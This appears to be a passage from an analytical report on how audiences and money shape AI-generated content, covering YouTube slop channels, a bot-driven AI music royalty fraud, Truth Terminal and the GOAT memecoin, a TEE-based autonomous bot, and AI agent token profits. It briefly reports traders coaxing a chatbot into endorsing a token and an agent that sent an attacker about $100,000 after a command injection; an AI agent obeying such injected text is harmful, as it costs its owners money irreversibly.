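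These two channels posted too few videos to fit the picture of an operator flooding a platform. The South Korean channel had only 140 videos, averaging 14 million views each, and the Indian one had just over 500. But Kapwing looked only at trending channels, so its sample leaves out everyone who tried the same thing and failed. An operator might also run many channels and have only one become popular. The Indian channel seems to have stuck to what worked, since many of its videos are variations on the same situations.

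Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and scrolled through 500 Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. None of the first 16 were AI-generated, but 104 of the 500 (21%) were. The headline of Down's article says the algorithm "force-feeds" AI-generated videos to users. Kapwing is more cautious and says only Google knows whether the ranking favours them or there are simply a lot of them. Kapwing tested one account once, so the 21% figure is a rough indication at best.

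News coverage of a study is good publicity for a company like Kapwing, although it is not obvious that this would bias the numbers in either direction. The Decoder quotes a YouTube spokesperson's reply that generative AI can make both high- and low-quality content, and that YouTube focuses on high-quality content however people make it.

### War news and celebrity trials

Two investigations followed particular networks or topics instead of the most popular channels. DFRLab, a research group that studies online disinformation, described 26 channels in English and Russian in *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026). Most of the channels used synthetic voices to read the news, and they mixed real events with invented ones. On 2 January 2026, for example, one falsely reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv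 in Ukraine. At least one channel had left a chatbot's suggestions for further edits in its video descriptions.

The channels also changed subject together. In the summer and autumn of 2025, several concentrated on Armenia and Azerbaijan. They then moved to Ukraine and US foreign policy, and some later turned to unrest in Iran. DFRLab considers this consistent with testing themes to see which get the most engagement. It is also consistent with a single owner following the news. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether the channels kept the themes that got more views than usual and dropped the rest, after allowing for how much other news outlets covered each subject.

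More than a billion of the network's views belong to a single channel. Some accounts are much older than the AI videos, with one dating from 2007. DFRLab suspects that the owners repurposed these accounts in 2025, so lifetime totals may include views of earlier, unrelated videos. DFRLab saw advertisements on the channels' videos but could not determine whether the owners received any of the ad revenue.

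Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found another 26 YouTube channels that used false claims and AI content to profit from the trial of the rapper Diddy. The channels got nearly 70 million views in a year from about 900 videos on the subject. The average of 78,000 views per video is well above the break-even point in the invented example, but a few popular videos could account for most of the total. Many of the videos cost little to make. One video of nearly half an hour combined old television clips with AI narration, attributed a made-up quotation to another rapper, and got 113,000 views.

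### TikTok and X

People also teach each other to make money from AI videos on TikTok. Tang and Wikström, of Queensland University of Technology, interviewed an entrepreneur who runs six TikTok accounts with more than 100,000 followers each. He also gives live tutorials, one of which had more than 1,000 viewers. Tang and Wikström point out that TikTok benefits from cheap AI content too, because people see advertisements as long as they keep scrolling. Many videos in one genre, about dancing pets and motorcycles, have had tens of millions of views.

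An entrepreneur with six large accounts is unusually successful, and his students may do much worse. But hit videos also influence later ones through teachers like him. An operator who never sees a hit's view counts may still copy its format because a teacher recommended it.

On X, the main concern has been payment for fake war footage. Hutchinson (2026) notes in *Can the apps stop AI slop?* that the platform has limited what people can earn from AI deepfakes, to reduce misinformation about the Iran war. The change suggests that X thought payments were encouraging such posts, but it does not show how many fakes were posted for money. Some people post false footage because they support one side or want attention.

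X could check whether payment motivated accounts to post fake footage by comparing accounts before and after the new rule. If it did, accounts in X's revenue-sharing programme should have cut back on fake footage more than accounts that were never eligible for payment. This would be a good test of the feedback loop because the rule changed only the reward.

### Songs for an audience of bots

Music streaming services usually put a share of their income into a royalty pool and divide it according to how often people play each song. Suppose the pool contains $1 million and listeners play songs 200 million times, so each play earns half a cent. If someone uses bots to add 10 million plays of their own songs, they collect about $47,600, and everybody else's royalties fall by the same total.

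The best-documented case involves Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), alleges that he used bots to play AI-generated songs billions of times and obtained more than $10 million in royalties. In an October 2017 email to himself, Smith calculated the income from 1,040 bot accounts. Each could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 plays. At half a cent per play, the accounts would earn $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year. Each account would earn about $95 a month, far more than a subscription costs.

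Smith needed many songs because too many plays of any one song would look suspicious. He first used a small catalogue of existing music and tried to sell fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs. In 2018 he began working with the head of an AI music company, which agreed to supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month for the greater of $2,000 or 15% of the streaming income. At the minimum payment, a song cost between $0.20 and $2. The supplier told him that the songs were not "music" but "instant music". Smith gave the songs and their supposed performers random names, such as "Zygotic Washstands" and "Calm Baseball".

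Smith's own bots played the songs, so the play counts didn't measure what people like. But Smith did get feedback from the platforms' fraud detection. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote to a partner in May 2019. A few weeks later he asked for another 10,000 songs so that he could spread the plays more thinly. The threat of removal influenced what he uploaded next, so fraud detection took the place of an audience in a feedback loop that favored having many songs with few plays each. Prosecutors said that improvements in the AI music also made the scheme harder to detect.

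Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). He agreed to forfeit more than $8 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. The indictment alleged he had taken more than that. His bots generated 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026).

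### How much AI music people hear

The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to its announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). On the busiest days, these tracks make up more than half of the new music it receives. But they account for only 1 to 3% of plays, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. If that rate still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks could be as little as 0.15 to 0.45% of all plays.

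Deezer concludes that the main purpose of uploading AI tracks is fraud. The figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because they measure plays, not uploads. A few operators with bots could generate most of the plays even if most uploaders were hobbyists whose tracks nobody plays. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, so it benefits if those companies think the problem is serious.

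The low number of genuine plays reflects more than listeners' taste. Deezer leaves the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, so people mostly have to look for them. Comparing AI tracks with all other music is also unfair to new tracks, because listeners spend much of their time on older songs. A comparison with human-made tracks uploaded on the same day and recommended equally often would be more informative.

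Nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, according to *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026). In the survey, which covered other people, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. One track is a low threshold, and someone may have added it without listening closely. But bots do not usually change streaming services, so these figures are good evidence that AI music reaches some real listeners and that many of them don't know it.

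### Failed uploads and fake followers

Most AI uploads probably fail. Some videos on the war channels that DFRLab studied had fewer than ten views, and the smallest channel had 13 subscribers. In July 2026, Deezer said it would delete AI tracks that nobody had played for at least six months, as PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reported. Deezer probably has many such tracks, or it would not need the rule. The business could still be profitable, because an operator with very low costs needs only a few hits.

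Failures make the feedback harder to use. An operator whose first 50 videos each got a handful of views has learned very little about what people want, and may well give up. Others may copy a popular format after its audience has tired of it. A typical operator would therefore improve more slowly than in the simple example, where themes keep their appeal from one batch to the next.

Fake followers can also mislead anyone trying to learn from a successful account. DiResta and Goldstein describe a touring band's Facebook Page with about 9,400 followers. In late December 2023 someone took it over, renamed it "Life Nature" and began posting AI images. It gained 328,900 followers in a week, more than its few new posts could plausibly have attracted. Fifty of the 125 Pages they studied had changed their names, often from a completely different subject. An operator who copied the pictures on such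 a Page might be copying something few real people had chosen to follow.

Not all bulk AI content is meant to make money. OpenAI's October 2026 report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes an Iranian influence campaign that used ChatGPT. Its operators invented seven Western journalists, and nearly 100 articles appeared under those names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The campaign also included mass commenting.

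A Russian campaign in the same report relied heavily on people. It hired researchers in Latin America who apparently did not know who they were working for, and much of what its front organisation published seemed to be the researchers' own work (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

Neither campaign depended on platform payouts. Someone who earns a living from views has to change or stop when nobody watches, but a political sponsor can keep paying for comments that nobody reads. A large volume of AI content is therefore poor evidence that an audience is rewarding it.

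## Truth Terminal and the GOAT token

Sometimes the audience provides the money. Followers of Truth Terminal, a chatbot that has posted on X since June 2024, rewarded it by buying crypto tokens and sending some to its wallet. The best known of these tokens, GOAT, reached a market capitalisation of about $1.3 billion in November 2024, and news stories called the chatbot the first AI millionaire. But its creator, Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher from New Zealand, chose which of its drafts to post and controlled its wallet.

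| Date | Event | Who acted | Return paths open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2024 | Two chatbots begin an endless conversation on a public website | Ayrey set it up, and the models wrote the text | Ayrey's choice of what to publicise |
| 17 June 2024 | Truth Terminal's first post on X | Ayrey trained the model and supervised its posts | Users' messages in the prompt; Ayrey's choice |
| July 2024 | A $50,000 grant in bitcoin | Marc Andreessen, after an exchange with the bot | The same, plus money that could pay for more training |
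| July and August 2024 | The bot's posts propose tokens, and users seek its attention | The bot, Ayrey and users | Users' messages in the prompt; Ayrey's choice |
| 10 October 2024 | GOAT appears and the bot endorses it | An anonymous user, traders, the bot and Ayrey | The same, but now traders gain if the bot mentions their token |
| 15 October 2024 | GOAT's price doubles | Another X account and traders | The same, with more traders sending messages |
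| 2024 or 2025 | A filter reduces the bot's dealings with crypto accounts | Ayrey | A narrower path through the prompt |
| January 2025 | A foundation takes on the bot's assets | Ayrey and a committee | Money that could pay for more training |

### From a private joke to a public bot

Ayrey's first project, the Infinite Backrooms, connected two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and published their conversations. According to Pirate Wires, about a third of some 9,000 conversations drifted toward ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. This resembles the "spiritual bliss" that Anthropic later reported in Claude Opus 4. Ayrey's prompts had encouraged the drift, focusing one copy on themes such as consciousness and telling the other to simulate a computer.

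In one conversation, the copies made up a religion about "goatse", an obscene image that people used to shock each other with in the early 2000s. Ayrey picked it out of thousands of conversations because he thought it was "quite a sticky meme" and expected it to spread. In April 2024 he published a mock-academic paper about it, with Claude as co-author.

Ayrey then created Truth Terminal by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on records of his own chats, because he wanted a copy of himself that could talk to Claude. Pirate Wires reports that a coding error filled the training data with moments when Claude had refused a request, and that the resulting model resembled an attention-seeking teenager. The bot had no followers yet, so its provocative style came from this data.

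Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* dates the bot's first post about goatse to 7 July 2024. A day later Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, began an exchange with it. The bot asked for $10,000 to $15,000 for "ai tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security, among other things. Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin, which he called an unconditional research grant, to a wallet Ayrey had created. Daily Dot could not tell whether the bot had any way to use the wallet, and noted that whoever controlled it soon moved most of the money through other wallets.

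The bot also suggested selling a token only to people who had engaged with it enough. Users responded by "farming" interactions with the bot, according to Squiffs in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*. In August, the bot described another token, called TRUTH, whose holders could vote on what the bot made next, according to a community-written page on DEX Screener. The project never issued an official token.

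### How GOAT took off

In October 2024 the bot wrote about something called "Goatseus Maximus" and added that it would keep writing about Goatseus Maximus until it existed. On 10 October an anonymous user created a token with that name on Pump.fun and tagged the bot. Squiffs reports that traders who had bought GOAT then coaxed the bot into discussing the token, until the bot posted, "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana." This post had only about 210 likes and 60,200 views after six days, but a few buyers can raise a token's price a lot.

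GOAT's market capitalisation started at about $4,000, soon reached $19 million and had passed $150 million by 14 October. On 15 October an X account known for alarming posts about AI wrote that Andreessen had sent an AI agent money "to help it escape into the wild" and that the agent had "spawned" a token. DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* reports that the price doubled by the end of the day. Many people took the post to mean that the chatbot had created GOAT. Ayrey and Andreessen both denied any involvement in creating it, and Andreessen said he owned none.

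The viral post cannot explain the first $150 million. The endorsement may explain some of it, but it came on launch day, so there is no earlier period to compare it with. GOAT also had an unusually good story before the bot endorsed it, including a famous investor and three months of posts about goatse.

On 20 October, Truth Terminal misspelled "groups" as "grouops", and GOAT holders began to suspect that a person was writing its posts. The token fell by nearly 60% in response before partly recovering, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. Ayrey replied that the bot's spelling got worse the longer it read X, because it imitated what it had read in that session. This is plausible, since language models continue the style of the text they are given, and it means that a typo is weak evidence of who wrote a post.

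During the panic, Ayrey disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT, then worth about $490,000. In a statement translated in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, he said that other people had given him the tokens and that he had passed some on to friends and AI researchers. He said he had not traded since the excitement began, because he knew too much about how the bot worked to trade fairly. He also said that he managed the bot's wallet, which held 1.93 million GOAT according to IQ.wiki. Together the two holdings made up about 0.3% of the supply, so Ayrey had a financial interest in the price, but a much smaller share than memecoin creators often keep.

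### From 2025 to late 2026

In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation to look after the bot's wallets and intellectual property. According to CryptoRank, lawyers had looked for a way to assign the tokens to the project without leaving him with a huge tax bill based on their paper value. On 21 January the project privately sold some of its Fartcoin, another memecoin that traders had launched around the bot's jokes, and used part of the proceeds to buy more GOAT. GOAT's price rose, which CoinGape attributed partly to Ayrey's promise to eventually donate his own GOAT.

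GOAT peaked at $1.36 on 17 November 2024, according to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus* page. On 12 August 2026 it traded at $0.0138, 99% below that peak, with a market capitalisation of $13.8 million, according to Delta's *Goatseus Maximus* page.

The bot still posts on X, and Ayrey still decides which replies go out. The project's eventual goal is for the bot to become a legal person, but the project's official wiki lists the "legal container" for the bot's assets as in progress, according to Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal*. People still hold the money on the bot's behalf two years after it made headlines as an AI millionaire.

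### What the audience changed

The clearest evidence that the audience influenced the bot's posts is a complaint Ayrey made shortly after GOAT launched. He wrote that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling" and that he would have to rethink how the bot handled mentions. Branches are possible continuations of the bot's text, and all of them promoted tokens because messages about tokens had filled its prompt.

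This could have formed a feedback loop. After the bot endorsed GOAT and the price rose, other traders saw that a mention might be worth a lot of money. They made thousands of tokens in the bot's honour, messaged it constantly and sent tokens to its wallet. The more messages it received about tokens, the more likely it was to post about them. In one case, it posted about a token after a user threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave.

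Each link has only anecdotal support. Nobody has published the bot's prompts alongside its posts, or compared its output on days with many token messages and days with few. Ayrey later built a filter that reduced the bot's dealings with crypto accounts, which offered a chance to make such a comparison. If the messages were driving the posts about tokens, those posts should have become rarer as soon as he switched the filter on, even while prices stayed high.

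It is less clear that audience reactions ever changed the model's weights. Neither the Pirate Wires profile nor Ayrey's interview in Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* mentions retraining on likes, replies or prices. DL News says the bot is based on Llama 3.1, which Meta released five weeks after the bot's first post. If DL News is right, Ayrey must have later moved the bot to a newer model, but this would not show that he trained that model on followers' reactions.

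Ayrey had the means to retrain Truth Terminal. ChainCatcher's *Official statement from Argentina*, a page of assorted crypto news, reports that the foundation could afford to hire staff and buy graphics chips. In 2025 Ayrey's research lab, Upward Spiral, was also planning to train models, including Truth Terminal, on "pro-social" material. The bot was talking to invited guests on the lab's forum at the time, and Pirate Wires reports that it was often "sweet". The guests' own tone may explain this, since friendlier prompts usually lead to friendlier replies.

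The feedback loop also runs through Ayrey's own behaviour. In October 2024 he wrote that AI agents are subject to "audience capture", in which a performer gradually becomes whatever the audience rewards. He evidently thought it could affect him too, because he told people that he kept his investment in GOAT low to avoid being "memetically captured". The holding was still worth half a million dollars, and someone who picks posts while owning the token may unconsciously favour those that help its price.

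### Memes as future training data

Ayrey describes the project as a study of how ideas spread, and the bot often wrote about memetic fitness. He says in Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* that a coin gives people an extra incentive to spread a meme. In terms of the replicator equation, a token raises the meme's copying rate because its holders gain when more people hear the meme. This effect lasts only while people expect the price to rise, so a meme that spreads this way may stop spreading when the price falls.

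*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) calls GOAT a "vivid illustration" of hyperstition, the idea that a fiction can make itself real by spreading. The bot wrote about Goatseus Maximus, and soon people could buy a token of that name. Anyone could launch a token on Pump.fun in minutes, and almost any catchphrase from a popular account could become one, so GOAT's launch was less remarkable than the number of people who bought it.

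Ayrey also expects today's memes to influence future models. He told Agnew that "the memes we put out into the world today become tomorrow's souls" and proposed filling future training data with several trillion tokens (here, pieces of text) of hopeful writing about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* found that models trained on extra documents about well-behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices, which gives the general idea some support.

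However, Truth Terminal is a poor guide to how easily this would work. Ayrey says about 500 megabytes of text was enough for the bot to absorb his way of thinking, but he used that text for fine-tuning, where a small amount of data can change a model substantially. That amount would be a tiny part of the text a company uses to train a new model from scratch. Nobody has shown that the many articles and posts about Truth Terminal changed the behaviour of any later model.

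### Who was steering?

Some accounts treat the bot as the main actor. In *Truth Terminal*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) call it an "autonomous chatbot" that generates its content independently, and Arkham (2024), a company that tracks crypto transactions, wrote that the bot's autonomy let it influence financial markets. The bot's words did matter, and a model wrote the endorsement. The bot had also been posting about goatse for three months before GOAT existed, so it cannot have started posting about it to promote the token.

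An AI can influence a market without planning to. Truth Terminal did not create GOAT, and there is no sign that it worked out how to raise the token's price. Traders asked it for an endorsement until it gave one.

Another possibility is that Truth Terminal was mainly a performance by Ayrey. He said in July 2024 that there was "no unsupervised posting yet", and told Agnew that he selected branches and worked toward novel ones. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* says that he approved the posts and may have nudged the bot toward Andreessen. But Ayrey also said that the bot "writes all of its own tweets" and that he did not inject messages into its prompts.

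These statements are compatible, because a person can change what an account says without writing any of its posts. If one draft in twenty praises a token, someone who looks at ten drafts will find at least one that does 40% of the time. By choosing which drafts to post, that person could make such posts eight times as common or eliminate them. Ayrey could still choose only from what the bot wrote, and when every draft promoted a coin, he could only post one of them, post nothing or change the prompt.

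How much he intervened is uncertain. He said he monitored the account in case the bot wrote something racist, and that he had deleted only two posts, both showing the goatse image. But he could also reject posts before they appeared, so the number of deletions is a bad measure of his control. Publishing the rejected drafts would show whether he mostly removed offensive material or shaped the bot's character.

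The price is easiest to explain through the traders' actions. They made the token, asked for the endorsement, spread the story and bought. They also sold when a typo cast doubt on the story, which suggests that many of them had bought because they believed an AI was acting alone, or because they hoped to sell to others who believed it. But they also needed the bot to respond to their messages and Ayrey, its operator, to let the endorsement through.

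### Proving that no human is involved

Nobody outside the project could check how independent the bot was, because Ayrey had the password to its X account and the keys to its wallet. A post he typed himself would look just like one the model wrote. A promise to stop interfering would not have helped, since he could not prove that he no longer knew the password.

Developers from Nous Research, an AI company, and the crypto project Teleport/Flashbots tried to solve this problem with a bot called TEE_HEE. It ran inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or alter while it is running. The developers gave the program the passwords to an email account and an X account, and it then locked them out:

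1. It checked that the email account had no recovery options and changed the password to one that it had generated.
2. It did the same for the X account, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions that would let someone back in.
3. It created the key to its Ethereum wallet inside the chip and never sent it out.
4. The chip produced a signed certificate containing the X account's name and a fingerprint of the software.

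Anyone can build the software from the published code and check that its fingerprint matches the one on the certificate. If the fingerprints match, the program has sole control of the account, and nobody is choosing among its drafts or writing posts by hand.

The guarantee had limits, most of which the developers point out. The program revealed the passwords to them after seven days so they could recover the account, and they could switch off the machine at any time. The language model ran elsewhere, through a service called OpenRouter, so observers had to trust OpenRouter to pass on the model's real answers.

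The certificate also shows only that nobody interfered after the bot started. The developers still wrote the code that decided when it posted and what went into its prompt, and a bot instructed to praise a token could pass the same test. The same setup could not have settled whether Truth Terminal's personality came from Ayrey's training data, but it could have prevented him from choosing which drafts to post, making it much easier to test how users' messages affected the posts.

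### Agents that can spend their own money

Having a human approve each step also provides some protection. Truth Terminal's followers could talk it into endorsing a token but not into emptying its wallet, because Ayrey controlled the wallet. Later agents have had more direct access to money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025, since updated) describes two that lost some of their funds.

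In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone about $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Marino and Juels add that this raised the price of Solana's coin, SOL, by 32%, which is hard to believe for a coin worth tens of billions of dollars. AIxbt, an agent that posts about crypto markets, sent an attacker about $100,000 in cryptocurrency after what the paper calls a command injection attack, which means slipping an instruction into the text that a program processes.

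Both incidents show that outside text can influence an agent's payments as well as its posts. Neither shows a feedback loop, because there is no evidence that the loss changed what the agent posted next. Ayrey could delete a bad post after it appeared, but crypto payments usually can't be reversed, so reviewing them afterwards is too late.

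## Who gained and lost on AI agent tokens

Truth Terminal was a single bot with a famous token, but by September 2025 people had launched more than 17,000 agents on Virtuals Protocol, a platform that lets creators sell tokens associated with their agents. Public blockchains record every transfer of these tokens, so researchers can estimate who made money without private company data.

### Launching an agent with a token

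Creating an agent on Virtuals costs 100 VIRTUAL, the platform's own token, according to the South Korean exchange Coinone. People then buy the agent's token on a bonding curve, paying in VIRTUAL, so demand for any agent's token also creates demand for VIRTUAL. Once buyers have put in 42,000 VIRTUAL, the agent's token moves to an ordinary trading pool, and the platform locks the pool's funds for ten years.

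ElizaOS is open-source software for building agents. It became popular in late 2024 through ai16z, an investment project with its own token and a trading agent. The Defiant reported that in April 2025 ElizaOS's developers opened a launch site, auto.fun, where users can start from a template such as a "Twitter bot". ElizaOS's *Auto.fun Launch and Updates* (2025) lists a flat fee of 6 SOL when a token graduates.

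Virtuals and auto.fun collect trading fees whether or not token holders profit. Virtuals charges 1% on trades. TokenRadar's *Virtuals Protocol (VIRTUAL)* says that the platform keeps the whole fee before graduation, and that afterwards 70% goes to the agent's creator and 30% to an incentive scheme. Forkast, however, reports a 70/30 split before graduation. On auto.fun, creators receive 90% of the rights to a graduated token's trading fees. The site uses the other 10% to buy ai16z tokens, and ElizaOS's *Autofun Tokenomics* presents these purchases as a benefit to ai16z holders.

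Trades of a graduated token on Virtuals carry a 1% fee, and the token's creator receives 70% of it. If people trade $10 million worth of the token, the fees come to $100,000 and the creator gets $70,000. This gives creators a reason to keep people trading, and a spike followed by a crash may produce more trading than steady growth. Someone who buys and then sells pays the fee twice, losing about 2% even if the price does not move.

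Some newer schemes try to tie a token to what its agent earns. Pump.fun lets developers set aside a share of an agent's revenue to buy back and destroy its tokens, according to The Defiant's *Pumpfun Launches Automated Buyback Tool for AI Agent Tokens*. This helps holders only if the agent has revenue. On Virtuals, agents had completed about 2.28 million jobs by 7 October 2026 for $4.08 million in total, or about $1.80 per job. Coin Bureau (2026) notes that these figures come from the platform, and that owning an agent's token does not automatically mean owning part of its business.

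### How to calculate a wallet's profit

The most detailed study of who gained and lost is *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* by Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026). They examined 11 AI agent projects on Solana, including Truth Terminal. Each had a token and a known treasury, the wallet that holds the project's investments. They estimated the profits of 925,323 wallets that had held these tokens.

The researchers recorded each wallet's balance at the end of every day. They counted an increase as a purchase at that day's median price and a decrease as a sale, and assumed that a wallet sold its oldest tokens first. A wallet's total profit was

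profit = R + (q × p − C)

where R is the profit on tokens already sold, q is the number of tokens left, p is the current price and C is what the remaining tokens cost. Suppose a wallet buys 1,000 tokens at $0.10 and another 1,000 at $0.30, then sells 1,000 at $0.50. The sale makes $400, because it uses up the cheaper tokens. If the price then falls to $0.05, the remaining tokens are worth $50 but cost $300, so the total profit is $150.

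This method treats gifts and other transfers as purchases. If a developer gives a friend a million tokens when the price is $0.01, and the friend later sells them at that price, the friend has made $10,000 but the formula gives zero. The study may therefore understate the gains of insiders who received tokens for free.

Wallets also don't correspond one-to-one with people, because one trader can use dozens of wallets and an exchange can hold tokens for thousands of customers in a single wallet. The paper does not describe removing wallets that belong to exchanges or trading pools, and a few of these could greatly affect the totals.

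### Who made money

By the end of February 2026, the wallets had a combined loss of $191.7 million. About 28% were in profit, 62% had lost money and the rest had broken even. The winners had gained about $2.2 billion and the losers had lost about $2.4 billion. The top 1% of profitable wallets, 2,590 in all, had made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains. They made up 0.3% of all the wallets in the study and had gained an average of about $700,000 each.

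| Project | Wallets | In profit | Median result | Largest gain | Largest loss | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | 323,320 | 26.1% | −$3.93 | $158.2 million | $75.5 million | about −$4.5 million |
| Truth Terminal (GOAT) | 287,946 | 35.8% | −$0.01 | $7.0 million | $96.8 million | +$24.1 million |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | 23.7% | −$0.19 | $20.1 million | $43.9 million | +$8.4 million |
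| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | 6.2% | −$29.69 | $28,900 | $56.7 million | about −$166 million |
| Seven others | 81,642 | 4.3% to 27.5% | −$21.05 to $0 | $345,200 | $3.2 million | about −$54 million |

The combined loss is a poor measure of how the typical holder did. Aiccelerate DAO had 1% of the wallets but accounted for about 86% of the net loss. The largest losses in the first four rows belong to four wallets and add up to $273 million, more than the net loss for all holders. If some of those wallets belong to exchanges, the combined loss could be badly wrong.

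The share of wallets that lost money is more reliable, because a few very large wallets barely affect it. Most holders lost money, but the median loss was less than $30 in every project.

GOAT had the highest share of wallets in profit, and its holders made money overall, which is surprising for a token that lost most of its peak value. One possible reason is that many late buyers used exchanges. They would have no wallets of their own in the data, while the early holders who sold to them would show a profit. The largest loss on GOAT, $96.8 million, is nearly 14 times the largest gain, so it could easily be from an exchange's wallet holding many customers' tokens. Without it, the combined profit would be about $121 million.

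Yu and colleagues give two figures for token holders' peak combined profit, $3.85 billion in one passage and about $2.4 billion in others, and both are mostly unrealized gains.

The projects' own treasuries were still up $34.3 million, also on paper, but holders generally had no reliable way to receive any of it. Holders' results can also differ from the treasury's, as with Truth Terminal, whose treasury had lost money while GOAT holders as a group had gained.

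Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and Zhao works at Ava Labs, a blockchain company. Their employers have an interest in crypto's reputation, but the researchers report the losses openly. This conflict of interest is more likely to affect their interpretation. They compare the pattern of gains to that of Ponzi schemes, but attribute it to an immature market and say that platforms did not necessarily intend it. The blockchain records are public, so other researchers can check the figures.

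### Prices that peaked together

Yu and colleagues dated the peak market capitalisation of ten agents' tokens, and seven of the peaks fell between 26 December 2024 and 14 January 2025. If buyers had rewarded agents for good work, the tokens should have peaked at different times. The clustering suggests that buyers were responding more to a shared story about AI agents than to what any one agent did.

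The wider crypto market also fell in 2025, but by much less. Agent tokens fell by an average of 93% from their peaks, while Solana's coin, SOL, fell by 54% from its peak to its lowest point. Some agent projects also held other projects' tokens, so a fall in one token could directly reduce another project's assets. Aiccelerate's treasury held the token of bAInance Labs, which in turn held the token of kotopia.

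Token values also had little to do with the money agents managed. At their separate peaks, ai16z's tokens were worth $2.7 billion and its treasury $23 million, a ratio of about 118 to 1. For Axelrod, a trading agent on Virtuals, the figures were $22.7 million and $2,244, a ratio of about 10,100 to 1. The paper says the ratio for a third agent, Vader AI, also exceeded 10,000, but the paper's own figures give about 5,200. For established crypto lending and trading services such as Aave and Uniswap, the ratio is below 1.

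The comparison with those services is imperfect, because buyers of an agent's token may have been paying for software that they expected to make money later. The ratios also varied widely and were below 2 for two of the ten agents. But nearly all the treasuries peaked in value after the agent's token did. If successful trading had driven the token prices, the treasuries should usually have grown first.

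Many of the agents may not have been trading. In a separate sample of ten well-known projects, only three traded with pooled money. Even when a project's wallet was public, the researchers could not tell whether an AI or a person had approved a trade. The ElizaOS team told them that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight, and the Virtuals team said that few agents on its platform could do advanced trading.

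A token's price is therefore a poor guide for an operator who wants to improve an agent. In January 2025, the token would probably have risen and then crashed whether the operator had just made the agent ruder or more polite. An operator who responded to the price would mostly be learning from changes in market sentiment.

### The market in late 2026

High prices could also influence AI output by encouraging people to launch more agents. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) counted 979 tokens with a combined market capitalisation of $16.03 billion on 1 September 2026. Infrastructure, such as blockchains and computing networks, accounted for about three-quarters of that value, and the count excluded 216 tokens listed only as AI memecoins. CoinGecko's *Top AI Agents Coins by Market Cap*, which covers a narrower category, put the total at $2.79 billion in mid-2026.

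Shen and colleagues also followed 275 tokens from April 2025. By September 2026, 195 were still trading, but the group's value had fallen from $18.05 billion to $11.48 billion. Among the projects the researchers classified, the number with a listed token rose from 387 in March 2025 to 854 in August 2026, while the tokens' combined value fell from $23.12 billion to $15.19 billion.

People kept launching tokens as prices fell, which suggests that rising prices were not their only motive. They may have continued because launching a token is cheap and creators can earn trading fees even in a falling market. The economics resemble those of AI slop. Most of the new tokens attracted little money, and 39% of all tokens in the September 2026 count were worth less than $100,000.

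Shen and colleagues' data also allow a rough test of whether buyers rewarded work on the software. Of 364 projects with a token and public code, 227 (62%) had updated their code in the previous 180 days. Of these, 53% had a token worth more than $1 million, compared with 36% of the projects without a recent update. Continued work may attract buyers, but a valuable token can also pay for more work. Among another 441 projects with public code but no token, a similar share (60%) had updated their code in the same period. However, these projects were newer on average, which makes recent updates more likely.

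### Whether token income changes what agents post

An agent built with ElizaOS can easily receive information about its own token. Before the language model responds to a message, modules called providers can add wallet balances, prices and earlier conversations to its prompt. Other modules then update the agent's memory. But operators choose which modules to use and do not have to disclose them, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether an agent receives its token's price.

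There is little direct evidence that income from tokens has changed agents' posts. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) suggests that agents' humour, sarcasm and absurdity could attract attention to their tokens, but says this needs more research. Truth Terminal wrote provocatively before it had a token, so style alone is weak evidence of such a change.

AIXBT is an AI agent that posts about crypto on X, drawing on social media and blockchain data. It has its own token, which had about 421,000 holders in November 2025. According to BeInCrypto's *AI Agent AiXBT Shilled 416 Tokens With a 48% Win Rate*, it had promoted 416 tokens by January 2025. Of these, 48% had gained value, and the average return across all 416 was 19%. Since fewer than half gained, the ones that did must have risen much more, on average, than the others fell.

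These figures do not show that AIXBT moved prices. The tally does not compare the tokens with similar ones that the agent never mentioned, and many crypto tokens were rising in late 2024. AIXBT also looks for tokens that people are already discussing, so some of them would probably have risen anyway.

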